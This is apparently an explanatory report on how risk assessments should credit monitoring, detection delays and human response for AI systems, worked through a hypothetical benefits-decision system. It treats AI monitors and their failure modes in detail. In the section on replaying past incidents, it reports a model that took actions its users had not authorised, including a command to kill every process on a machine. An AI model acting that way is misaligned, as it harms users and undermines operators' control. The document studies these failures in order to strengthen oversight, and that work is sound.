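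Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, with no separate factor for detectability. Detecting a fault counts only if it makes harm less likely. For instance, an alarm on an infusion pump reduces the probability of injury only if a nurse hears it and can act in time.

The same approach works for the benefits system if the assessor defines the harm as a fault that produces more than 30 extra refusals. With only the monthly audit, nearly every fault exceeds that threshold. With the monitor, about 10% would. The operator needs evidence of both detection and response to justify the 10% figure, but would need only evidence of detection to justify a good detection rating.

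### NVIDIA's risk score

Detectability does have a factor of its own in the framework of the chip maker NVIDIA. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, the company's own document, give this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4. Each of the other terms can be 0.5, 1 or 2, with the higher values for hazards that are permanent, instantaneous, latent or random. The total ranges from 1 to 64.

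The formula includes how long a hazard lasts and how easily someone can detect it, both of which matter for detection credit. But its severity term depends only on duration and speed of onset, not on how many people are harmed or how badly. An hour without a film recommendation could therefore get the same score as an hour without a working ventilator. A separate, preliminary step in the framework does consider the setting, and puts healthcare in a higher risk category than entertainment. Simkin and colleagues also say they care more about comparing risks than about the exact value of each one.

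However, the score is too coarse to measure detection credit. Suppose an assessor rates the benefits fault 2 for frequency, 2 for duration, 0.5 for speed of onset, 2 for detectability and 2 for predictability. The score is 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20. If the monitor makes the fault "easily detectable", detectability falls to 0.5 and the score to 12.5. If the assessor also decides that the fault is now "transient", duration falls to 0.5 and the score to 5. But the fault is shorter only because the monitor detects it, so one improvement has lowered two factors. The score would also be the same whether detection took 2 hours or 20, if the assessor chose the same labels.

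Simkin and colleagues include a template in which three controls reduce the score for a disinformation hazard from 49 to 5. Blocking toxic prompts lowers likelihood, rate limiting slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. The template does not show how much of the reduction comes from each control. No combination of the published values can produce 49; the closest possible score is 48. An assessor should therefore treat the template as an illustration of the layout, not as evidence that such controls reduce risk tenfold. A watermark, for example, limits the spread of disinformation only if someone checks for it and then removes or labels the content.

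### A formula from finance

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula that banks use to estimate expected losses on loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and by the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, the paper multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

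Detection enters through severity:

Severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ is the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of remedying it once detected. If an operator detects 90% of incidents in time and can remedy 80% of those, ψ is 0.72. That leaves 28% of the harm, while an assessor who considered only detection would expect 10% to remain.

If every detected fault is remedied, the formula gives 2,160 × (1 − 0.9) = 216 refusals per fault in the benefits example, compared with 232 in the earlier calculation. The difference is the harm done before containment in detected incidents, which the formula leaves out. This hardly matters here, because staff can correct those refusals before payday, but it would matter for a system that did serious damage in the first hour.

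Nagaraj and Lee warn that ψ tends to fall as magnitude rises. A capable attacker who does great damage will also suppress logs and act too quickly for anyone to repair the damage. This pattern, called *wrong-way risk* in finance, makes multiplying averages unsafe. Suppose nine incidents in ten cost $1,000 each, with a ψ of 0.9, and the tenth is an attack that costs $10,000, with a ψ of 0.3. The average magnitude is $1,900 and the average ψ is 0.84. Multiplying $1,900 by 1 − 0.84 gives an average loss of $304 per incident, but calculating the loss for each kind of incident before averaging gives $790.

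The effect also appears in their simulation of 500,000 sessions with an AI agent, 3% of which involve an attack. In the attack sessions, harmful actions become more likely, the blast radius grows, and ψ drops from 0.85 to 0.25. The expected loss per session is $1,775, but treating the factors as independent gives only $838. The 99th-percentile loss of $16,764 is also misleading, because the 1% of sessions that exceeded it lost about $166,000 on average.

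Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters for illustration, so the results show that the problem can be large, but not how large it is in practice. When there is no attacker, more harmful incidents can instead be easier to detect. A benefits update that added 60 wrongful refusals an hour would probably be easier to detect than one that added 6. But if the same update also corrupted the data the monitor reads, the largest faults would be the hardest to detect. An assessor should ask for separate coverage figures for the most harmful incidents rather than apply an overall average to them.

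### Counting the same credit twice

The finance formula applies detection credit to severity, while ISO 14971 applies it to probability. Either approach can work, but an assessor who uses both for the same monitor counts the credit twice. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that quantitative modelling should make clear whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood or the severity of harm.

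In the benefits example, the mistake is easy to make. The assessor reasons that the monitor detects 90% of faults, so harmful faults now happen 0.2 times a year instead of twice. The assessor then takes the expected harm per fault from the earlier calculation, which already includes the monitor, and multiplies the two:

| Calculation | Extra refusals per year |
|---|---|
| 2 faults × 232 | 464 |
| 0.2 missed faults × 2,160, plus 1.8 detected faults × 18 | 464 |
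| 0.2 missed faults × 232 | 46 |

The last row is wrong by a factor of about ten because it combines the frequency of missed faults (0.2) with the average severity of all faults (232 refusals). Missed faults produce 2,160 refusals each. Srivastava avoids this error by defining the failure and the harm before estimating anything, and by making each later factor conditional on the earlier ones, so if the frequency is for missed faults, the severity must be too.

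Sometimes the incident data already reflects the monitor's effect. An operator might count two serious incidents in ten years and take 0.2 a year as its starting frequency. If the monitor was running for all ten years, the count already excludes the faults it caught in time, so reducing 0.2 by another 90% would credit the monitor twice. The assessor therefore needs to know which safeguards were active during the period the data covers, and whether the count includes incidents that staff contained before any harm occurred.

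An assessment can credit two safeguards when each prevents harm that the other doesn't. Suppose the operator adds a test that rejects half of the faulty updates before release, reducing their frequency from two a year to one. The expected yearly harm would also halve, from 464 refusals to 232, if the test and the monitor found different kinds of fault, so that the monitor still detected 90% of the faulty updates that passed the test.

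If the test and the monitor check for the same signs, the test will mostly reject updates that the monitor would have caught anyway. Of every 100 faulty updates, the monitor would detect 90 and miss 10. If the test rejects 50 of those 90, the remaining 50 include all 10 that the monitor misses, so the monitor's coverage falls to 80%. The expected harm per remaining fault is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 2,160, or 446 refusals. With one remaining fault a year, the test has halved the number of incidents but reduced the yearly harm by only 4%.

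## Testing whether incidents will be detected, and how soon

The benefits operator claims that its monitor detects 90% of faulty updates within 2 hours. The credit depends heavily on the first figure and somewhat on the second, and the operator has no evidence for either. Real faults occur only twice a year, so it would take many years to learn from them how good the monitor is. Testers have to introduce faults and see which ones anybody notices.

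### Listing failures and their signals

The work starts with a list of the ways the system could fail or do harm. For each one, the assessor writes down the first sign that would appear and who or what would have to recognise it. In the benefits example, the signs differ a great deal:

| Kind of failure | First sign | How testers could introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| An update wrongly refuses claimants of all sorts | The refusal rate rises within hours | Run a known bad update on a copy of the system |
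| An update wrongly refuses everyone in one small group | That group's refusal rate jumps, but the overall rate barely moves | Change the rule for that group only |
| Accuracy declines over several months | No single day looks unusual | Add a few more errors each week |
| The monitor stops receiving data | None, unless someone checks the monitor | Cut the data feed |
| Every decision is correct, but claimants misunderstand the letters asking for documents | Missed deadlines and calls to advice charities | Send test letters to volunteers |

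If the benefits system sent confusing letters, people could miss a deadline and lose money while the monitor showed nothing unusual, because there would be no technical error. Srivastava treats harm from a system that meets all its requirements as separate from harm caused by failure, and calls for monitoring that detects "harmful effects, not only technical errors". For the benefits system, that means counting missed payments as well as wrong decisions.

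Some harms never show up in the operator's own data. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when harm is spread thinly over many people, detecting it may depend entirely on reports from those affected. The operator can also test this reporting route by having a volunteer phone the call centre with an invented complaint about a wrongful refusal, then timing how long the complaint takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the system.

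If a kind of failure produces no signal that anyone collects, its coverage is zero, and the operator doesn't need a test to show this. Srivastava's method records a lack of signals from an unmonitored source of harm as "Unresolved", never as evidence of safety.

### Running a seeded-fault test

Seeding faults in the live benefits system would cause it to wrongly refuse real people's claims. Testers can instead run the faulty update on a copy of the system, feed it recent claims, and show its output to the monitor and the staff as though it came from the live system. During the test, someone else has to watch the real system and make sure nobody switches it off by mistake.

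People look harder when they know that a test is under way and have nothing else to do. Srivastava would credit human oversight only if someone has measured it with seeded errors at a realistic workload. So the seeded faults should arrive unannounced, among the usual number of other alerts, and on ordinary nights and weekends. If an alert appears after 20 minutes but an analyst opens it only after 3 hours, testers should record a detection delay of 3 hours. (How people react to alerts also determines the response time, which needs evidence of its own.)

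If the monitor runs every 4 hours, a tester who always introduces the fault just before a run will measure almost no delay. Introducing faults at random times gives a fair average delay, and introducing a few just after a run shows the worst case. Srivastava also wants tests under heavy load, during partial outages, and while the monitor itself is failing.

The people who built the monitor should not choose all the faults, since they are likely to choose the ones they had in mind when they built it. For high-consequence claims, Srivastava gives no credit to oversight that a team has measured on itself. Keeping some faults secret between rounds of testing also helps, because nobody can then tune the monitor to them.

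For each seeded fault, the testers record the start time, the first signal, the time of detection and what led to it. If nobody has detected a fault when the test ends, they record a miss and how long the fault ran. An average delay that leaves out the misses can make detection look faster than it is. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested software that raises an alarm when a language model starts to make things up. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm in the cases they caught. But at the same rate of false alarms, every detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

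### What one overall rate hides

Suppose the testers seed 100 faults in the benefits system. Ninety increase refusals among claimants of all kinds, and staff detect all ninety, in 2 hours on average. Each of the other ten affects one small group, and nobody detects any of them. The operator can truthfully report 90% coverage and an average delay of 2 hours, the figures it claimed.

But the 90% depends on how many faults of each kind the testers seeded. If they had seeded fifty of each, measured coverage would have been 50%. The useful result is 100% for one kind and 0% for the other. To combine them, the assessor needs to know how often each kind occurs in practice. If one of the two faults each year is of the undetected kind, the expected harm is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 2,160, or 1,089 extra refusals per fault, compared with 232 under the operator's claim.

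If nobody knows the real mix of faults, the assessor can credit the monitor only for the kinds it has been shown to detect, and leave the others at the 360 hours that the monthly audit allows.

A monitor may miss the most harmful faults of a given kind, so testers should vary the size of the seeded faults and report the results by size. They also need enough faults of each kind, because detecting ten out of ten is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

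### Delay and false alarms

The benefits system normally makes 3 wrongful refusals an hour, and 9 an hour during the fault. A monitor that raised an alarm at every wrongful refusal would be very fast, but its false alarms would soon lead staff to ignore it. Waiting for a hundred wrongful refusals would almost eliminate false alarms, but the alarm would come far too late. A claimed detection delay is therefore of little use without the monitor's false-alarm rate.

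A standard way to manage this trade-off is the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*. The monitor keeps a running score that rises with each wrong decision, falls a little with each correct one, and never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. An article on monitoring surgeons, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, gives the amounts to add when each outcome is either good or bad. Each amount is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability after the change to its probability before.

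In the benefits example, a wrongful refusal is three times as likely during the fault, so each one adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. A correct decision is slightly less likely during the fault (97% against 99%), so each one subtracts about 0.02. About 54 correct decisions therefore cancel one error. The score keeps falling back to zero in normal operation, when errors come once in 100 decisions, but climbs during the fault, when they come once in 33.

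The average climb per decision during the fault is 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.02, which comes to 0.0132 without rounding. This is the information that each decision carries about the change, measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. As Itkin sets out, the average delay is then, to a first approximation:

Average delay ≈ ln(average number of decisions between false alarms) ÷ information per decision

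If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 decisions, or about one every two weeks, the delay is 11.5 ÷ 0.0132, or about 875 decisions. At 300 decisions an hour, that is 2.9 hours. To cut the delay to the claimed 2 hours, the operator would have to accept a false alarm about every 9 hours.

The formula overstates the delay here, because it is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. When the score is at zero, only a cluster of errors can set off a false alarm, and such clusters rarely start in normal operation, so the threshold can be much lower than the formula implies. A closer calculation gives an average delay of about 450 decisions, or 1.5 hours, with the same false-alarm rate. With an average delay of 2 hours, there would be only about one false alarm every three months. The operator's claim is therefore possible in principle, and the assessor should ask for a simulation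 rather than reject the claim because of the formula. A simulation would also show how often an unlucky run of correct decisions delays the alarm beyond 4 hours, which is the latest that detection can come if containment takes an hour.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 175 decisions, or 35 minutes. The size of the fault affects the delay much more. Each decision provides about three times as much evidence of a fault that raises wrongful refusals to 5% as of one that raises them to 3%. A tester who seeded only 5% faults would therefore report delays about a third as long as the operator should expect for a 3% fault.

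Looking in the right place can matter even more. Suppose an update wrongly refuses everyone in a group that makes up 2% of claimants. That also adds about 6 wrongful refusals an hour, so a monitor of the overall error rate would detect the problem no faster than before. But a separate score for that group would rise by ln 100, or 4.6, with every decision, and three refusals in a row would raise an alarm. At 6 claims an hour from the group, that takes half an hour. The operator could keep a separate score for each of 50 groups of that size and still have only about one false alarm per million decisions in total, because each decision counts towards only one score.

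The cost of fewer false alarms also appears in tests on medical AI. *KAISEN* (2026) applied CUSUM to models that predict patients' risk of 16 diseases, with a deliberate shift halfway through each of 48 runs:

| Alarm threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows | 59 |
| Middle | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows | 27 |
| Highest | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows | 11 |

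The highest threshold cut false alarms by about 80%, but it nearly doubled the average detection delay and missed three more shifts. These averages exclude missed shifts, each of which lasted about 20 windows (batches of data), until the end of the run. Counting each miss as a 20-window delay raises the lowest threshold's average from 1.46 windows to about 4.2.

### A theoretical limit on delay

An operator might prefer a mathematical guarantee to a long series of tests. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that estimates hidden levels of risk from an AI system's behaviour and acts when an estimate passes a set limit. They prove that after a lasting change, the expected detection delay is at most Δ ÷ c monitor cycles. Δ is the distance between the estimate at onset and the level at which the risk will settle, and c is the estimate's minimum average progress per cycle, after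 an allowance for noise.

Invented numbers show how the theorem's guarantee weakens as noise increases. Suppose the estimate starts at 0, the limit is 6, the risk will settle at 10, and each cycle closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Without noise, the estimate would pass the limit in 9 cycles. With modest noise, a standard deviation of 0.25 per cycle, the theorem guarantees only that it will do so within 50. If the noise doubles, the guaranteed maximum rises to more than 9,000 cycles, and with slightly more noise than that, the theorem guarantees no maximum.

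The proof also assumes that the monitor has the details of the new regime from the moment that regime begins, and uses them correctly. In the benefits example, somebody would have to tell the monitor as soon as a fault raised wrongful refusals to 3%. CUSUM requires a guess at the size of the change but not its timing, which is what the operator wants to find out. Banerjee and Raju call the conditions restrictive for arbitrary real-world shifts. Their theorem may help engineers design a monitor, but it can't replace a measured delay.

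### When the truth arrives late

The CUSUM figures for the benefits system assume that someone knows immediately whether each decision is wrong. But the operator learns of most wrongful refusals through appeals, which arrive weeks later. Even a well-designed monitor could miss the 5-hour limit by a month if it counted successful appeals.

Staff could check decisions as the system makes them. If they checked one in ten, getting through the 875 decisions in the short formula would take 29 hours instead of 2.9. Even the closer calculation gives about 15 hours, three times the time available.

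The operator could also monitor a figure it knows immediately, such as the share of all claims that the system refuses. Suppose this is normally 20% and the fault raises it to 22%. The number of extra refusals is the same, but they are now mixed in with 60 ordinary refusals an hour, and each decision carries less than a tenth as much information. The delay would be about 31 hours by the short formula and more than 10 hours by the closer one.

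A more promising method is to run old claims, whose correct outcomes are known, through the live system. With 300 of these an hour, the operator would learn of every error on them immediately, and the 1.5-hour average would again be realistic. This works only for faults that affect old and new claims alike, so it would not detect an update that misread a form introduced last week.

The operator's claim of 2 hours therefore depends on what the monitor measures, which the operator has yet to say.

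In medicine, too, detection can be delayed because measuring an AI's accuracy requires knowing the true outcomes. For this reason, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, concludes that methods based on measured accuracy suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and very short delays when CUSUM is used to monitor the share of cancers that the AI finds. But the study simulated declines in that share using existing scans, and a clinic can't calculate the share until doctors know which patients had cancer.

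The time it takes to learn the true outcome varies with the task. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes became available after 1 to 3 days for a system that predicted patient deterioration, 3 to 14 days for one that predicted sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks for one that supported diagnosis.

All four systems got worse, though nobody had changed them. In the first six months, the deterioration model's score for ranking patients by risk barely fell, from 0.82 to 0.81, but the probabilities it gave became much less reliable. Their calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. In the fourth system, which used scans, the ranking worsened noticeably while the calibration slope was still close to 1. An operator who monitored only one of the two measures would have detected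 the decline late in at least one system.

Kopanitsa also found that missing inputs and late-arriving data gave earlier warning than outcomes did, because staff can observe both as soon as the system makes a prediction. For the benefits system, the equivalent might be a rise in claims with blank income fields. But Kopanitsa analyzed past records and did not set an alarm threshold, so the study doesn't show how many days sooner anyone would have detected the decline or how many false alarms there would have been.

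Faster signals can also change which failures a monitor detects. *CGR-CUSUM* compared ways of finding hospitals where too many implants fail. A chart that recorded whether each implant had lasted a year lagged a year behind charts that counted failures as they happened. But the faster charts missed two hospitals that the slower one found, and flagged one or two others that the slower one did not. An operator who replaces a slow signal with a fast one should measure coverage again.

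Automation can delay or remove the evidence that would reveal an AI system's mistakes. When an AI system reports normal chest X-rays on its own, radiologists no longer provide the second opinions that used to reveal mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of these X-rays, and warns that reports of harm are unlikely to be enough because people report so few problems with medical devices. Few operators seem ready to do this kind of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

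### Replaying past incidents

An operator can test a new monitor by recreating past incidents with the monitor in place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test. After a model that works alone for long periods took actions its users had not authorised, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

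This is better evidence than a description of the monitor, because the failures really happened. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, the detection delays or the false-alarm rate, so an assessor could not work out coverage or exposure time. OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay. If the model behaves well the second time, the testers should count that run as neither a detection nor a miss, because there was no misbehaviour to detect.

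A replay can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it omits any kind of misbehaviour that the old safeguards and the staff always missed, however often it occurs. OpenAI also designed the new safeguards in response to the incidents it had seen, which made them more likely to catch those incidents in a replay. Catching them shows that the operator has closed known gaps, but gives very little evidence about whether the safeguards would detect new kinds of failure. To test that, the operator still needs seeded faults that the monitor's designers have not seen.

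The monitor may also have changed since the replay. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has continued to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It aims to do this without weakening the safeguards, but reducing false alarms usually slows detection or causes more misses. The operator should therefore repeat the replay after each such change.

An assessor should check how the operator rates the severity of incidents that its monitor missed. In one of OpenAI's low-severity examples, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command timed out and never ran, so the harm was low, but the monitor did nothing to prevent greater harm. When crediting detection, an assessor should count a miss like that at the severity it would have had if the command had worked.

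## Response-time assumptions

The benefits operator claims that its staff contain a faulty update within 1 hour of detecting it. Harm is done after 5 hours, so if detection takes the claimed 2 hours, staff have 3 hours left, which is enough if the 1-hour claim holds. Whether it holds depends on who is awake, whose permission they need and whether the off switch works. The assessor should ask the operator to write these assumptions down and then test them.

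### The parts of a response

Six things have to happen between an alert and containment, and each can fail for its own reasons:

| Part | Assumption to record | How to test it in an unannounced drill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the alert | A person is on duty at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, and few other alerts compete for attention | Send the alert at random hours, sometimes among many others, and time how long it stays unopened |
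| They believe it | Recent false alarms have not taught staff to ignore alerts | Count how many drill alerts staff dismiss |
| They understand it | The person on duty can tell a bad update from an ordinary run of refusals | Provide only the data that staff would really have, and time the diagnosis |
| Someone with authority decides | A named person may stop the system without asking anyone else, and has a deputy | Make the first person on the call list unreachable |
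| Staff carry out the stop | They have the access rights they need, and the fallback works | Have the night staff stop a copy of the system and start the fallback |
| The effects end | Queued letters and scheduled jobs stop too | Count wrongful refusals until no new ones appear |

An alert counts as detection only once someone has read it and not dismissed it, so the first two parts belong to the detection delay, and the operator's claimed hour covers the other four. If the monitoring team stops timing when it sends the alert, and the response team starts timing when someone opens it, neither figure includes the hours the alert sat unread.

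Handovers between people also take time. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, distinguishes worrying that something may be wrong from realising that there is an error, and lists telling someone who can act as a separate activity after each. If a night analyst has to phone a manager, who then has to phone the software team, the operator should time both calls.

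Adelard also separates controlling an error, which stops further harm, from correcting it, which prevents a repeat. Staff can sometimes stop the harm before they know the cause. In the benefits example, they could restore last week's version as soon as they see that wrongful refusals rose after the update, and look for the fault the next morning. If the operator's procedure requires them to explain the rise first, the response could take hours longer.

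Adelard's report says any monitor needs a recovery strategy, and that the fallback for an AI system will probably be a person, because conventional software can rarely do the same job. The benefits system decides 300 claims an hour. If a caseworker needs ten minutes for each claim, replacing the system would take 50 caseworkers, and the operator is unlikely to have them at night. Restoring the earlier version is more realistic, if somebody has kept it and checked that it still runs.

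### Minimum times for people

Process engineers commonly give no credit for an operator's response to an alarm unless the operator has at least 10 minutes to respond, and some companies require more. The operator may be busy when the alarm sounds, has to work out the cause, and may then need to send a colleague across the site to close a valve. Nuclear designers commonly aim for a plant that needs no operator action for roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident. Many alarms may sound at once, and a hasty mistake could make the accident worse, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe while the crew works out what has happened. Both figures are conventions that vary between companies and countries, so an assessor who uses one should cite the rule it comes from.

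The 3 hours available in the benefits example are well above both minimums. But those minimums assume a trained crew already at the controls, while the benefits operator may be relying on one on-call analyst who is asleep.

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that handing control from a machine to a person is itself also a hazard. The machine may alert the person too late, or the person may take over without understanding the state of the plant. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American plant, where operators did not complete a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod. Reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

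In automated driving, the minimum time allowed for a driver to respond is measured in seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*, early enough to allow "sufficient time" for a safe handover. It keeps driving in the meantime and must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop, but it must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before it begins to do so. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

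The system must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond, but the regulation does not assume that every driver will do so in that time. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. It then needs about 160 metres more to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the maximum deceleration that the regulation normally allows. If the system cannot continue past a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to complete both the 10-second wait and the stop before reaching that point.

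The system must also keep checking that the driver could respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. The benefits operator could similarly send the duty analyst a test message every hour and call the deputy if nobody acknowledges it. It would then learn before a fault occurred that the analyst was unavailable.

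### Time available and time required

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely people are to fail at a safety-critical task. For a task with a deadline, the analyst compares the time available with the time required. The benefits staff have 3 hours available, which is the time to harm minus the detection delay. The time they require varies between incidents, so the analyst describes it with a probability distribution and calculates how often it exceeds 3 hours.

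Most responses may be quick while a few take far longer, and a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, describes this pattern fairly well. Suppose the median response takes 1 hour and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8. About two-thirds of responses then take between 27 minutes and 2 hours 14 minutes. The share that comes too late is:

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(3 ÷ 1) ÷ 0.8) = 1 − Φ(1.37) ≈ 8.5%

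Φ(1.37) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 1.37. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Median response | Log standard deviation | Late responses, with 3 hours available |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1 hour | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 14% |
| 2 hours | 0.8 | 31% |

An operator that reports only a median response time of 1 hour has therefore not given the assessor enough information. The time available to respond matters just as much. If detection took 4 hours instead of 2, only 1 hour would remain, and half of all responses would be late.

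The late responses raise the expected harm only from 232 extra refusals per fault to 234, but they make the harm pass the tolerated level much more often. The monitor misses 10% of faults, and staff contain 8.5% of the rest too late, so about 18% of faults last longer than 5 hours. With two faults a year, the yearly chance of at least one such fault rises from 19% to 32%.

People can also respond in time but do the wrong thing, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the working code from seven servers. Human reliability analysis assigns this kind of error a separate probability, which depends on training, stress and the clarity of the procedure. If 5% of the timely responses in the benefits example were wrong, the share of failed responses would rise from 8.5% to 13%.

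### What drills should measure

A drill can begin where a seeded-fault test ends, when the alert appears. Testers then time how long staff take to stop the copy of the system from producing wrongful refusals. The operator should also stop the live system at least once, at a planned, quiet hour, because a stop that works on a copy may fail on the live system.

Drills held only in office hours can greatly understate how often responses are late. Suppose responses are due within 3 hours, and the median response time is 40 minutes during a 40-hour working week and 2 hours at other times, with a log standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases. Then 3% of responses would be late in the office-hours drills, compared with 31% at other times. If faults are equally likely to be detected at any hour of the week, 24% of responses would be late overall.

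Timing each part of the response in a separate exercise can also underestimate how often the whole response runs late. Suppose the four parts after detection each have a median of 15 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.8. If delays in the parts were independent, only 2 or 3% of responses would take longer than 3 hours. But one tired analyst may be slow at everything on the same night, and if all four parts slow down together, the figure rises to 8.5%. The operator therefore needs some end-to-end drills, and enough of them to include nights when the whole response is slow. As with seeded faults, ten successes in ten drills would not be enough.

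### When people rely on the system

Faulty updates occur only twice a year, so the benefits staff may see months of good output before a bad decision. People who rely on automation that usually works tend to check it less and to trust it over other evidence, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research on this from several fields. People sometimes assume all is well because the automation raised no alert, and sometimes follow its wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

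Most of the numbers on how people respond to automated advice come from medicine. In a randomised study of written cases across 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no statistically significant difference. In other controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

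These studies measured errors in judgement, not delays, so an assessor can't convert their results into extra minutes of response time. They do suggest that staff will sometimes dismiss a true alert if another AI tool has labelled it as noise. They also give a reason to distrust what staff say in interviews about how they would respond. Stein describes pilots who had said that a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but who shut one down after such an alert in a simulator. The benefits staff may be equally wrong about what they would do at 3 a.m.

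Adding a second reviewer may not help as much as the operator expects. In one experiment that Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. So if each reviewer misses 10% of faults, an assessor should not assume that two will miss only 1%. Training helps more when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures than when it only warns them that failures are possible, though some bias remains. So unannounced drills can improve the response as well as measure it.

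### Stopping automatically

An automatic stop avoids the wait for a person. If the benefits system stopped as soon as the monitor recognised a fault, a detected fault would last 2 hours on average and produce 12 extra refusals. A detected fault would last longer than 5 hours only if detection took that long.

However, every false alarm would then stop the system. The CUSUM monitor described earlier raised about one false alarm every three months when its average detection delay was 2 hours, and about one every two weeks when the delay was 1.5 hours. That would mean 4 false stops a year at the slower setting and 26 at the faster one, while the monitor would detect fewer than two real faults a year. If staff took 6 hours to check and restart the system, each stop would delay 1,800 claims. False stops would therefore delay about 7,200 claims a year at the slower setting and nearly 47,000 at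 the faster one. The faster setting would prevent only 3 more wrongful refusals per detected fault.

The system could do less damage with a narrower stop that holds refusals for review while it continues to approve other claims. If it normally refuses 20% of claims, a 6-hour hold would delay about 360 refusal letters but would not delay payment of approved claims.

Stopping can itself be hazardous. A car that stopped in the fast lane whenever its software failed would endanger its passengers and everyone behind them. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes. Protective pauses in software can also have side effects. Some requests to OpenAI's models failed during a disruption of about 30 minutes. OpenAI traced the disruption to an interaction between the automated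 systems that allocate computing capacity. A protective circuit breaker had already paused some of their scheduling operations. Before crediting an automatic stop, an assessor should ask what depends on the system while it is stopped.

The assessment also needs evidence that the monitor will trigger the stop when it should. Adelard warns that some AI behaviour may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor it, and that nobody should treat a model's own confidence score as a probability. If a faulty update made the benefits system produce wrong outputs with high confidence scores, a stop triggered by low scores would never happen.

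### Response times for software agents

For AI agents that work through software tools, detection and response can take seconds. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into the working loop of agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-5 model. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, for example that copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder is an incident. After using a tool that a rule covers, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred. If one has, the agent carries out the rule's remedy, ends the task, and then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

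They measured how long each step took for three types of agent:

| Agent | Normal work | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 10.2 s | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 20.8 s | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Operates a web browser | 74.3 s | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |

Together, the check and the response took between 17 and 38 seconds, far less than any person on call would need. But timing started when a rule was triggered, after the agent had acted. In 18 of the 25 categories of risky coding task, the agent could not undo the harm, for example because it had posted sensitive files online. The times also exclude incidents that no rule covers. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the same risk categories they tested, so the agents faced fairly familiar dangers. The researchers caution against comparing these times with the days or months that companies report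 for containing security breaches.

The agents raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, which is encouraging but still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as about 4%. At that rate, an agent that carried out 1,000 such tasks a day would stop about 40 of them for no reason. The checks also made harmless tasks take about 40% longer.

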